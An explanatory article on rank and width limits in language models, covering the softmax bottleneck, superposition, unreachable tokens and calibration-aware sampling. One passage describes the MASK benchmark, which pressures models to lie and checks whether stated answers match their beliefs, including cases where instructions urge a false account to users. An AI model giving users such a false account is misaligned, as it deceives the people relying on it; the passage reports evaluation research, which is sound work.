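# Rank and dimensional bottlenecks in language models and their behavioral consequences

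## How a language model turns a vector into a prediction

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce longer text, software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that successive layers update.

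In large models, that vector has a few thousand entries, while the vocabulary may have 200,000 tokens or more, and there is no obvious limit on how many properties of a text could matter for the next word. Rank and dimensional bottlenecks are the limits that result from this mismatch. Researchers have attributed distorted probabilities, invented references and muddled details from long prompts to such limits, as well as internal states that are hard for people overseeing models to interpret. Some of these explanations have experimental support, while others rest mostly on mathematics. Evaluating them requires knowing where in the model each limit occurs.

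### The path of one token

Researchers still use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, because it is small enough to analyze in detail. When it processes the text "The capital of Australia is", it looks up the last token, "is", in a table called the embedding, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. The number of dimensions in this vector, here 768, is the model's *width*, or d.

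*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each layer as reading its input from the stream by multiplying the stream by one matrix, then adding its result back through another. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, which is how information about "Australia" reaches the vector at "is". The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately.

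Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They expected this bandwidth to be scarce because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons (its individual computing units) as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers writing to the stream and 100 per dimension in the later layers reading from it.

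After the last block the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the *output layer*, a matrix with one row of 768 numbers for every token. (Papers also call it the LM head or the unembedding.) Multiplying a row with the final vector entry by entry and summing gives that token's score, its *logit*. In symbols, z = Wh, where h is the final vector, W the output layer and z the list of 50,257 logits. The *softmax* function then turns scores into probabilities:

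pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Subtracting one shared vector from every row of W therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) do this in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* because it can make the matrix easier to compress. In the Australian example, a model that predicts correctly gives the highest probability to "Canberra", or to its first fragment.

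Newer models work the same way at larger sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a width of 2,880 for both open models. Kimi K3, a 2026 open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a width of 7,168 according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), and its vocabulary size comes from NVIDIA (2026). The Qwen figures below are from Kadav and colleagues. The parameter count for GPT-2 small is from *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), a reproduction of that model from random weights.

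| Model | Width | Vocabulary | Tokens per dimension | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 768 | 50,257 | 65 | 124 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 | 117 billion |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97 | about 4 billion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 7,168 | about 160,000 | 22 | 2.8 trillion |

Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but is only about nine times as wide. Some designers have started to change the residual stream itself. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path and that Kimi K3 lets later layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. Not every leading open model, therefore, still has each layer read one running sum.

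### Rank, with a matrix small enough to check

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Suppose a model has width 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a final vector (a, b).

| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit | Logit when (a, b) = (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | a | 2 | 0.22 |
| B | (0, 1) | b | 1 | 0.08 |
| C | (1, 1) | a + b | 3 | 0.61 |
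| D | (1, −1) | a − b | 1 | 0.08 |

Row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is their difference, so the rank is 2. An output layer with two columns has a rank of at most 2, however many tokens it scores.

Because of the low rank, the logits of C and D always add up to twice the logit of A, so after the softmax the probability of A is always the square root of the product of the probabilities of C and D (√(0.61 × 0.08) ≈ 0.22). This model therefore cannot express a context where C and D are equally good continuations and A is absurd. Whenever C and D are equally likely, A is exactly as likely as each of them, and training the layers below cannot change this as long as these four rows stay the same. GPT-2 small has 768 free numbers to set 50,257 logits, and the resulting limit on the next-token distributions it can express is called the *softmax bottleneck*. How much this limit worsens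 predictions on real text depends on which distributions real text requires.

The rank of a matrix can include directions in which the matrix has almost no effect. *Effective rank* counts only the directions with an appreciable effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how strongly GPT-2 small's output layer responds along each of its 768 directions. They found that the response drops sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, so roughly a dozen directions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits.

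### Three features in two dimensions

The limited number of dimensions also constrains how the model represents features in the residual stream. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is a country". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, though this is a hypothesis about trained models and not part of their design. In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. *Superposition* is the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes *interference*, which is the error that other active features introduce when one feature is read.

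Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an example that fits on a sheet of paper. Draw three arrows of length 1 from a single point in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The stored vector is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature's reading is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the stored vector and that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Features 2 and 3 are inactive, so their nonzero readings come from feature 1.

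This leak is harmless if features can never be negative, because replacing negative readings with zero recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. But if features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings become 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as when none is active, so no method of reading the vector can tell the two cases apart.

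Packing features like this is useful when they are *sparse*, meaning seldom active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data whose sparse features were known in advance, and the networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions. Claims about interference are much harder to check in a full-sized language model, because researchers don't know its features in advance and have to estimate them from its activity or weights.

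### Where each limit acts

A model's width limits it in three ways: it sets the size of the residual stream, caps the rank of the output layer, and helps determine the number of parameters. GPT-2 small's output layer alone has 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, parameters, close to a third of the model. People often conflate these limits, probably because they all depend on width. Training a wider model normally relaxes all three at once, so if it does better, a developer can't tell from the improvement alone which limit was holding the narrower model back.

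At the last step of prediction, a low-rank output layer may be unable to turn the final vector into the right probabilities, even if the vector contains everything needed for a good prediction. The expected failure is a distorted distribution, in which some token receives probability because of how its row in the output matrix relates to other rows. Low rank may also slow learning, because the error signal travels back through the same matrix during training. It cannot erase a fact from the layers below.

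The width of the residual stream limits each token position separately, at every layer. One would expect this to cause misreadings, such as attributing one person's property to another in a story, or an overseer's measuring instrument picking up several features at once. A long text does not have to fit into a single vector, though, because each earlier token keeps its own vector and attention can retrieve information from it. Width alone also doesn't limit how much information a vector can hold, since, as Shi and colleagues note, one number of unlimited precision could encode any message. Width becomes a limit only for a given numerical precision and a given method of recovering the features.

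A model's parameters limit how much it can retain from training, and their file size gives a crude upper bound. OpenAI lists 12.8 GiB for gpt-oss-20b and 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, so whatever the smaller model recalls without tools must be stored in 12.8 GiB. Missing or conflated facts are the expected symptoms of this limit. Limited storage is a poor explanation for losing track of something written in the prompt, because the model does not need to have memorized it.

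The two gpt-oss models share a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, but their parameter counts differ more than fivefold. At the highest reasoning setting and without tools, the larger model scores 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the smaller scores 71.5%. Their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition are nearly equal, at 92.5% and 91.7%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker performance on knowledge-related tasks to its size. Nominal width cannot explain the difference, since it is the same in both models. However, the comparison does not establish that the larger model does better because it can store more knowledge, since it also has 36 layers rather than 24 and its training took almost ten times as many GPU-hours.

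### Three ways to say "Sydney"

*Factual recall* means producing a fact from the parameters when the prompt does not contain it. If a model completes the sentence about Australia's capital with "Sydney", the error could have at least three different causes.

The model may lack the fact. In that case, its parameters don't link Australia to Canberra strongly enough, and it answers "Sydney" because that is a plausible city. If it gives this answer fluently and confidently, the answer is a *hallucination*, meaning a confident statement that is false or has no basis in what the model learned. Rewording the question should not help much. Limited storage is one possible cause of the missing fact.

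The model may instead store the fact but fail to use it. In that case, it answers "Canberra" when the question is worded differently, but with this wording the association does not reach the output. Interference in the residual stream could cause this failure. An attention layer that copies from the wrong position could also cause it, and that error need not involve a shortage of dimensions.

Even without a bottleneck, the model may represent the right answer but output a different one, for example because it was instructed to play along with a false story.

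The third possibility concerns *honesty*, which *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines as agreement between what a model states and what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The benchmark infers belief from the model's answers. It first gives the model a prompt that creates an incentive to lie, then asks about the same proposition three times without the pressure, and compares the answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one type of case in which the instructions privately give the model facts and encourage it to give the user a false account, so the benchmark needs no separate questions about belief. A model that sincerely answers Sydney both with and without pressure is inaccurate but honest. If its unpressured answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the benchmark records "no belief". That label covers both facts the model lacks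 and facts it retrieves only now and then, so the test is much better at identifying lies than at telling those two cases apart.

*Calibration* is a separate property. It is the agreement between the probability a model states or assigns and how often the model is right. If a calibrated model assigns 70% to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are correct. A model can be wrong very often and still be calibrated if its probabilities are suitably low. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier findings that the token probabilities of large models match their accuracy fairly well on question-answering tasks. These findings concern softmax probabilities and may not hold for the confidence a model expresses in words.

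Looking inside the model can help separate these cases to some extent. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe finds "Canberra" in the stream while the model outputs "Sydney", that is evidence that the model isn't missing the fact, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses the direction the probe found. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade claims about features. A claim ranks near the bottom of their scale if some decoder can extract the feature, and higher if altering the feature has been shown to change the model's behavior.

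Claims about the effects of bottlenecks should likewise be tested by changing the limit and checking whether the behavior changes. A theorem about rank or width can show that a model cannot produce some outputs, or that some readings must contain errors, but the model may never need those outputs, and its later layers may tolerate those errors. Comparing small models with large ones does not isolate the bottleneck, because too many other things change with size. Better evidence would come from lowering the rank of the output layer while keeping the width of the residual stream fixed, widening the stream at a fixed parameter count, or giving the same model more facts to store.

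## Which next-token distributions the output layer can express

The restriction on tokens A, C and D in the four-token model above is a small example of the softmax bottleneck. In 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proved a general version of this restriction and argued that it already limited the language models of the time. The proof is still valid, but later work has considerably weakened the argument about real models.

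### The rank theorem

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) treated language modeling as reproducing every entry in a very large table, A. The table has a row for every context and a column for every token, and each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. They assume that no probability is exactly zero, so that the logarithms exist.

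Now stack the model's final vectors, one per context, into a matrix H with d columns. The logits for all contexts are then HWᵀ, and because this is a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of d, its rank is at most d. To get from logits to log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number from each row, the logarithm of that row's denominator:

log P = HWᵀ − c1ᵀ

Here c is the column of those numbers and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The subtracted matrix has rank 1, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. If the true table A has rank greater than d + 1, the model's table cannot equal it, and the model assigns a wrong distribution in at least one context. Extra layers or training data don't help, because the bound holds however the model computes H. An unlimited number of contexts doesn't help either, since any finite subset with rank greater than d + 1 is enough to cause the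 failure.

Suppose a language has four tokens and four contexts, and in each context a different token has probability 0.7 while the other three have 0.1 each. The table of log-probabilities has rank 4, so a model of width 2 cannot reproduce all four distributions exactly, while width 3 is just enough. If the width-2 model's output rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square, then the final vector (1.63, 0) gives the first token its correct probability of 0.70, the tokens at the two neighboring corners 0.14 each and the token at the opposite corner 0.03. The theorem guarantees some error, but here it affects only how the remaining 0.3 is divided among the other tokens, the part of the distribution that matters least.

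### Averaging several softmaxes

Whether this affects real models depends on the rank of real language, which can't be computed because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the rank is high. The word "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely does in a textbook on US domestic history, and they expected countless such dependencies to produce a high-rank table. If the rank were low, adding and subtracting a few hundred basic patterns in different proportions would generate the next-word distribution for every context, and they knew of no such set of patterns in linguistics or cognitive science. Models at the time had widths of a few hundred and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words.

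These are reasonable grounds for expecting a high exact rank, but we can infer little from them about how much error a low-rank approximation would introduce, because tiny changes to a table can greatly increase its exact rank. For example, adding a tiny random number to every entry of a rank-1 table will almost certainly give it full rank, but a rank-1 table will still approximate it closely.

Their remedy was the *mixture of softmaxes*. The model computes several final vectors h₁, …, h_K for the same context, turns each into a full probability distribution with the same output layer, and takes a weighted average:

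p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · softmax(Whₖ)ₓ

The weights πₖ also depend on the context and sum to 1. Because the averaging comes after the exponentials, the logarithm of the result is no longer a linear function of d numbers, and the matrix of log-probabilities across contexts can have a rank as high as the vocabulary size. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not raise the rank, because the average is another vector of the same width.

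*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens, always including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 50. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the mixture reduced the perplexity of a strong recurrent network (the dominant design before transformers) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. On a much larger corpus of a billion words, perplexity fell from 42.8 to 37.1. Training usually took two to three times as long. One test sentence, about political reform in Poland and the Soviet Union, included the words "as the days go by the south". For the next token, the mixture ranked "africa" and "african" highest, followed by the end of the sentence and "korea", while a model that averaged its vectors before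 the softmax gave a 38% probability to the sentence ending there.

Yang and colleagues also tried to show that rank was the reason. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ordinary model's log-probabilities had a measured rank of 400, exactly its width, and the mixture's had 9,981. Predicting single characters, where a few dozen symbols fit easily into hundreds of dimensions, the mixture gave no improvement at all. They then varied the number of softmaxes on Penn Treebank:

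| Softmaxes averaged | Measured rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

The character experiment is a good control. The table is weaker evidence, because adding softmaxes changes more than the rank, and perplexity kept falling between 10 and 15 softmaxes even though the rank was already near its maximum.

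Other groups soon proposed ways to raise the rank with less computation. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid of the logit, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) passes the logits through a learned increasing function. Researchers could now vary the rank without averaging softmaxes. In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) built a large family of such output functions, whose log-probability tables had widely differing ranks, and found only a fairly weak correlation between rank and perplexity. They concluded that a high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for better predictions. The mixture of softmaxes did improve the earlier models, but probably not simply because it raised the rank from 400 to 9,981.

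### Tokens that can never win

A more concrete worry is that some tokens might be impossible to produce. Let a model of width 1 have three tokens whose output rows are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. For a final "vector" h, the logits are −h, 0 and h, and the middle token's probability is

p = 1 / (e^h + 1 + e^−h)

The sum e^h + e^−h is at least 2, so p is at most 1/3. It reaches 1/3 only at h = 0, where all three tokens are equally likely. The model therefore cannot assign the middle token a probability of 90%, even when that is the correct value.

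This happens because the middle row is an average of the other two, so its logit is the average of their logits and cannot exceed both. In more dimensions, a token can never have the highest logit if its row lies inside the shape spanned by the other rows (their convex hull). Adding one dimension is enough to fix the example. If the rows lie at different points on a circle, a final vector that points toward any one of them gives that token the highest logit. This works for any number of tokens, but it does not allow every ranking. With four tokens in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur.

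In 2020, Demeter and colleagues found signs of trapped tokens in small recurrent models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for them in 150 public models. A token can rank first if some final vector makes its logit larger than every other token's. This condition is a system of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve exactly. Solving it for every token in a vocabulary was too slow, so they began with a quick search. The search starts with the token's own row of the output matrix as the vector, and whenever another token ranks first, it reflects the vector across the boundary where the two tie. They used the exact method only for tokens that the search failed to rank first.

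All seven language models, including GPT-2 and Google's BERT, could produce every token, and the quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, and all 13 belonged to one family with a width of 512. The 427 distinct tokens affected were mostly single characters and garbled strings. Only two were recognizable word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and both came from quirks in how the software splits rare words. The rarity of unreachable tokens seems normal, since Grivas and colleagues expect none among 10,000 random output rows once there are more than about 30 dimensions.

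The search showed that a suitable final vector exists for nearly every token, but not that the layers below will ever produce it. It left 8, 3 and 366 tokens for the exact method in three translation models that differed only in their random starting weights. Grivas and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that tokens that were hard to find with the search might also be hard to learn.

### Two good answers on opposite corners

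A model can be able to put each token first and still be unable to put a particular pair of tokens first together. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give the example of a jester who is "debating whether to bow to the woman or the king first" and then "decided on the". The next word should be "woman" or "king". In many models, however, the rows for four related words approximately form a parallelogram:

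king + woman ≈ queen + man

If the equality is exact, the logits also satisfy it for every final vector. "King" and "woman" therefore cannot both score higher than both "queen" and "man", because their logits would then have a larger sum. This is the same restriction as the one on A, C and D.

When the parallelogram is only approximate, the two right answers can be the most probable, but only by a limited margin. In Chang and McCallum's illustration, the two sides differ by a vector of length less than 0.01 and the final vector has a length of at most 20, so the sums of logits can differ by at most 0.2. The geometric mean of the two right answers' probabilities would then be at most about 11% higher than that of the two wrong ones. Real rows may deviate from a parallelogram by more than this.

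This failure comes from dependent rows in the output layer, but these four rows are dependent because of training, not because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Four rows in a space of 768 dimensions have ample room to be independent. They line up because contexts that favor "queen" over "king" tend to favor "woman" over "man" by a similar amount. Chang and McCallum point out that a wider model has the same problem for as long as the parallelogram persists.

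Their experiment separates the effect of geometry from other difficulties quite well. They wrote sentences that offer a choice between two words, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 122,000 of them with the output layer frozen, and tested it on word pairs held out from training. Some pairs were opposite corners of a parallelogram, like "king" and "woman", and others shared an edge, like "king" and "queen". For capitals and common countries, replacing the ordinary softmax with a mixture of three softmaxes reduced perplexity from 3.30 to 2.18 on opposite corners, but only from 2.42 to 2.26 on edges. In one sentence about preferring either Paris or Germany, the ordinary model gave Paris 89%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%, while a mixture with their further additions gave Paris 54% and Germany 39%. The improvement was smaller for family words, the category that contains "king" and "queen", where the plain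 mixture reduced perplexity on opposite corners only from 2.95 to 2.82.

On ordinary web text, the gain is small. The plain mixture lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.63, and Chang and McCallum's extended version lowered it to 18.29. The extended version's improvement was three to five times larger in the most ambiguous 5–10% of contexts, as the geometric account predicts. They also suggested that some hallucinations and gender biases might have the same cause. For example, if a story could continue with "king" or "woman", a model that cannot balance the two might exaggerate the probability of whichever is more common in its training data. They didn't test this, and it seems to me much more speculative than the rest.

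### How much rank real text needs

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, directly measured how limiting the output layer's rank affects perplexity. They froze several pretrained models below the output layer and trained a new output layer on about 150 million tokens. The new layer was a product of two matrices, W = AB, whose inner dimension r capped its rank. Perplexity got noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

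The final vectors stay the same while the rank changes, so the loss must come from the output layer. The number warrants some caution because the frozen layers were trained with a full-width output layer and could not adjust their vectors for a narrower one.

Godey and colleagues also estimated the rank of text itself. They counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several collections of text, and measured how well a matrix of limited rank could approximate the resulting table. About 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, which became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. However, a high-rank table of probabilities does not prove that the output layer needs many dimensions, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns the logarithms of the probabilities, which can behave very differently. Suppose every context has exactly one possible next token, and each of 50,257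 tokens follows one context. The table of probabilities then has a rank of 50,257, and even the best approximation of rank 1,000 leaves a relative error of 99%. Yet a softmax over points on a circle can approximate this language arbitrarily closely with a width of 2. In Godey and colleagues' own comparison, the loss grew only slowly as the approximation of the output matrix got worse.

Godey and colleagues used the bottleneck to explain *saturation*, a decline in small models' performance late in training. In Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, models of up to 410 million parameters got worse at predicting text from their own training collection. Between its best and final checkpoints, the 160-million-parameter model fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Until around the same time, the directions in the small models'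 output layers had been growing more equal in strength, but then a few abruptly became dominant. On this account, a small model uses up the directions available in its output layer and then degenerates. The timing fits, but Godey and colleagues did not test whether a more expressive output layer would prevent the decline. Other limitations of small models could also explain it.

### Accurate probabilities for the likeliest tokens

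The strongest replies to the original claim concern only the tokens a model is likely to produce. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, for a vocabulary of any size, a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision.

The circle shows how this can work. When the final vector is zero, all V tokens have probability 1/V. As the vector grows in the direction of one token, that token's probability rises continuously toward 1. The most likely token always has a true probability of at least 1/V, so some length of the vector gives it exactly the right value. This would require very high precision, though. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighboring tokens are so close together that the final vector needs a length of about 100 million to give one of them a probability of one half. No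 real model would work this way. The result shows what two dimensions can express in principle, which Godey and Artzi distinguish from what training can find.

Real text often has several good continuations, so the more relevant result is for groups of tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive bounds showing that even an output layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large values of m. Their experiments with random and trained output layers support this. They therefore doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits large models.

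A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, describes the idea of the proof. Given m chosen tokens, one can solve for a final vector, built from those tokens' rows, that gives each of them a logit of exactly 1. If the rows are random, the other tokens' logits scatter around zero, and with high probability none of them reaches 1. Multiplying the final vector by a large number widens the gap until the other tokens have almost no probability, and small adjustments to the vector can make the m probabilities unequal.

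A rough calculation indicates how large m can be. If the rows are random and have a length of about 1, the other logits have a variance of about m/(d − m), and the highest of V such values lies around √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 as long as

m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

For GPT-2 small this comes to about 34 tokens, and for Kimi K3 to nearly 290. Vocabulary size affects m only through its logarithm, so quadrupling the vocabulary from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens reduces m by only about 11%. No output layer can freely set the probabilities of a group of more than d + 1 tokens, because setting the relative probabilities of m tokens takes m − 1 independent differences between logits, and a vector of d numbers can supply at most d of them. Basri and Jacobs also derive upper bounds of this kind for any trained output layer.

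This result is compatible with the jester example, which involved only four words. The proof concerns random rows and a randomly chosen group of tokens, and random rows almost never form a parallelogram. Trained rows sometimes do, and words that compete for the same place in a sentence are often related, which makes their rows likely to line up. An output layer may therefore handle nearly every group of 30 tokens and still fail on particular pairs that an English sentence requires.

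### A learned code that sometimes admits an extra token

The proof requires inverting a different matrix for every group of tokens. The LessWrong post's author finds it implausible that a trained network would do this, so they trained a very small one to see what it would do instead. It had a single hidden layer and a vocabulary much larger than its width. Its input was a weighted sum of the vectors for a few randomly chosen tokens, and its task was to assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others.

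It learned something that closely resembles a *Bloom filter*, a method that Burton Bloom devised in 1970 for recording a set of items in little space. For example, a row of 12 lamps, all initially off, can record a set of words if each word has a fixed random pattern of three lamps. Storing a word switches on its three lamps. If "cat" has lamps 1, 4 and 9, and "dog" has 2, 4 and 11, storing both lights 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11. A word passes the membership check if all three of its lamps are on, so a stored word always passes. "Tax", with lamps 1, 2 and 7, fails because lamp 7 is off, but "fox", with lamps 2, 9 and 11, passes although it was never stored.

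In the network, the dimensions of the vector play the part of the lamps:

1. Each token's input weights are either close to zero or clearly positive, which gives it a pattern of "on" positions.
2. Adding the tokens' vectors leaves some positions with larger values than others, because patterns overlap and the tokens have different weights. The hidden layer evens these out, so that every lit position has about the same value.
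3. Each token's output row checks the same pattern that its input weights define. Tokens whose patterns are fully lit share the highest logit, and a token that misses even one position scores distinctly lower.

On most inputs, the network gave nearly all the probability to the intended tokens, in almost equal shares. Very occasionally, an unrelated token's pattern happened to be fully active, and the network divided the probability about equally among that token and the intended ones, with nothing in the output to distinguish it from them.

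Most inputs produce almost no error and a few produce a complete one, whereas in the three-arrow example every inactive feature picked up some false signal. By the standard analysis of Bloom filters, the chance that a given outside token is wrongly admitted is about 0.62^(d/m) if the pattern size is chosen to minimize it. The code therefore works almost perfectly up to a certain number of tokens and then breaks down quickly. At GPT-2 small's width and vocabulary, a set of 24 tokens would admit an extra one about 1% of the time, while a set of 48 would admit about 23 extra tokens on average.

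The post states that there is no evidence of large models using such a code for their output. The toy network's task was also easier, since its input already consisted of the right tokens, whereas a language model has to work out what they are. The post's author could not fully explain why the probabilities came out as equal as they did. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports Bloom-filter-like behavior in real transformers, but in attention heads that detect whether a token has already appeared in the text, which is a different task. The toy network still shows that ordinary training can find a compact way to single out a few tokens from a large vocabulary, without the matrix inversions in Basri and Jacobs's proof.

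### What is left of the original claim

Yang and colleagues were right that a narrow output layer cannot reproduce a high-rank log-probability table exactly. But a model whose table has very low rank can still switch from "korea" to another continuation of "north" as the topic changes, with accurate probabilities for dozens of candidates. Their further claim, that a narrow output layer lacks the capacity to model how strongly language depends on context, therefore does not follow.

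The threshold of about 1,000 is the hardest result to reconcile with the newer proofs. By the rough formula above, a random output layer of rank 1,000 can handle some 44 tokens at once, so it isn't obvious why a lower rank should hurt. One possible reason is that some contexts have far more than 44 reasonable continuations. After "She was born in", for example, hundreds of places and years are possible. Another is that perplexity counts every token that actually occurs, including unlikely ones, which the proofs about top tokens don't cover. A third is that the low-rank layers could have expressed better predictions than training found. The experiment by Godey and colleagues doesn't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, GPT-2 small is below the threshold with its width of 768, while gpt-oss and Kimi K3 are well above it, and a larger vocabulary should raise the required rank only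 slowly.

In current large models, the rank limit can still matter when a group of words happens to have linearly dependent rows in the output matrix, or when a context has a very large number of good continuations. It can also cause errors on unlikely tokens, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) locates using the output matrix.

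## Calibration and the unused directions of the output layer

A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply, and underconfident if it is right more often. A low-rank output layer could in principle cause either error. Godey and Artzi showed that even a very narrow layer can give the most probable token its correct probability, so errors are more likely among the thousands of tokens that should have almost no probability. Software that always picks the most probable token would in theory be unaffected.

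### Why cutting off unlikely tokens helps

Text generation software often *truncates* the model's distribution, removing unlikely tokens before it samples each token. One common rule keeps the k most likely tokens. Another, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Without truncation, if unsuitable tokens have 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

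A narrow output layer is one possible source of these errors. Raising the logits of suitable words can also raise the logits of other words if their rows in the output layer are linearly dependent, as with "queen" and "man" in the jester sentence.

Finlayson and colleagues explain in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* why a cutoff can remove such tokens. Suppose a model never gives any token less than 90% of its true probability. If one token is impossible, the others have a combined true probability of 1, so the model gives them at least 0.9 and has at most 0.1 left for the impossible one. A cutoff at 0.1 therefore removes every impossible token. More generally, if no log-probability is more than δ too low, a safe cutoff is

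τ = 1 − e^(−δ)

This holds whatever causes the errors, so the success of truncation is not evidence that rank causes them. The guarantee is also weak at realistic settings. One of the cutoffs that Finlayson and colleagues tested was at most 0.002. At that cutoff, the theorem guarantees safety only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than 0.2%, and real models surely make larger underestimates.

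### Checking a token against the output matrix

A cutoff always removes the less likely of two tokens first, even if the likelier one is the mistake. *Basis-aware sampling*, which Finlayson and colleagues propose, can do the reverse. It relies on a property of the final vector that minimizes the training loss in a given context:

Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*

Here p̂ is the model's distribution and p* is the true one. The equation means that weighting the rows of the output matrix by the model's probabilities gives the same average as weighting them by the true probabilities. If the averages differed, moving the final vector in the direction of the difference would reduce the loss. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but they must satisfy this equation, which rules out many distributions. A token is suspect if at least one of the remaining distributions gives it a probability of zero.

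Their example has a width of 1 and three tokens, with output rows 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. A final vector of 2.55 gives the tokens probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%, so the average row, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.585. They assume that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's estimate.

- Token 1 may be impossible. A distribution with 70% on token 2 and 30% on token 3 has the same average and stays within the limits.
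- Token 2 must be possible, because without it the average could not exceed 0.55.
- Token 3 must be possible too. Without it, token 1 would need a probability of about 78%, and its limit is 63%.

The method therefore rejects token 1 and keeps token 3, although the model assigns token 1 about twice the probability of token 3. An ordinary cutoff based on the same assumption would be 0.47 and would keep only token 2.

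Each check requires solving a large system of linear equations and inequalities, which took over a minute for GPT-2. Using only the strongest 20 or so directions of the output matrix reduced this to about a second. Likely tokens need no check, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

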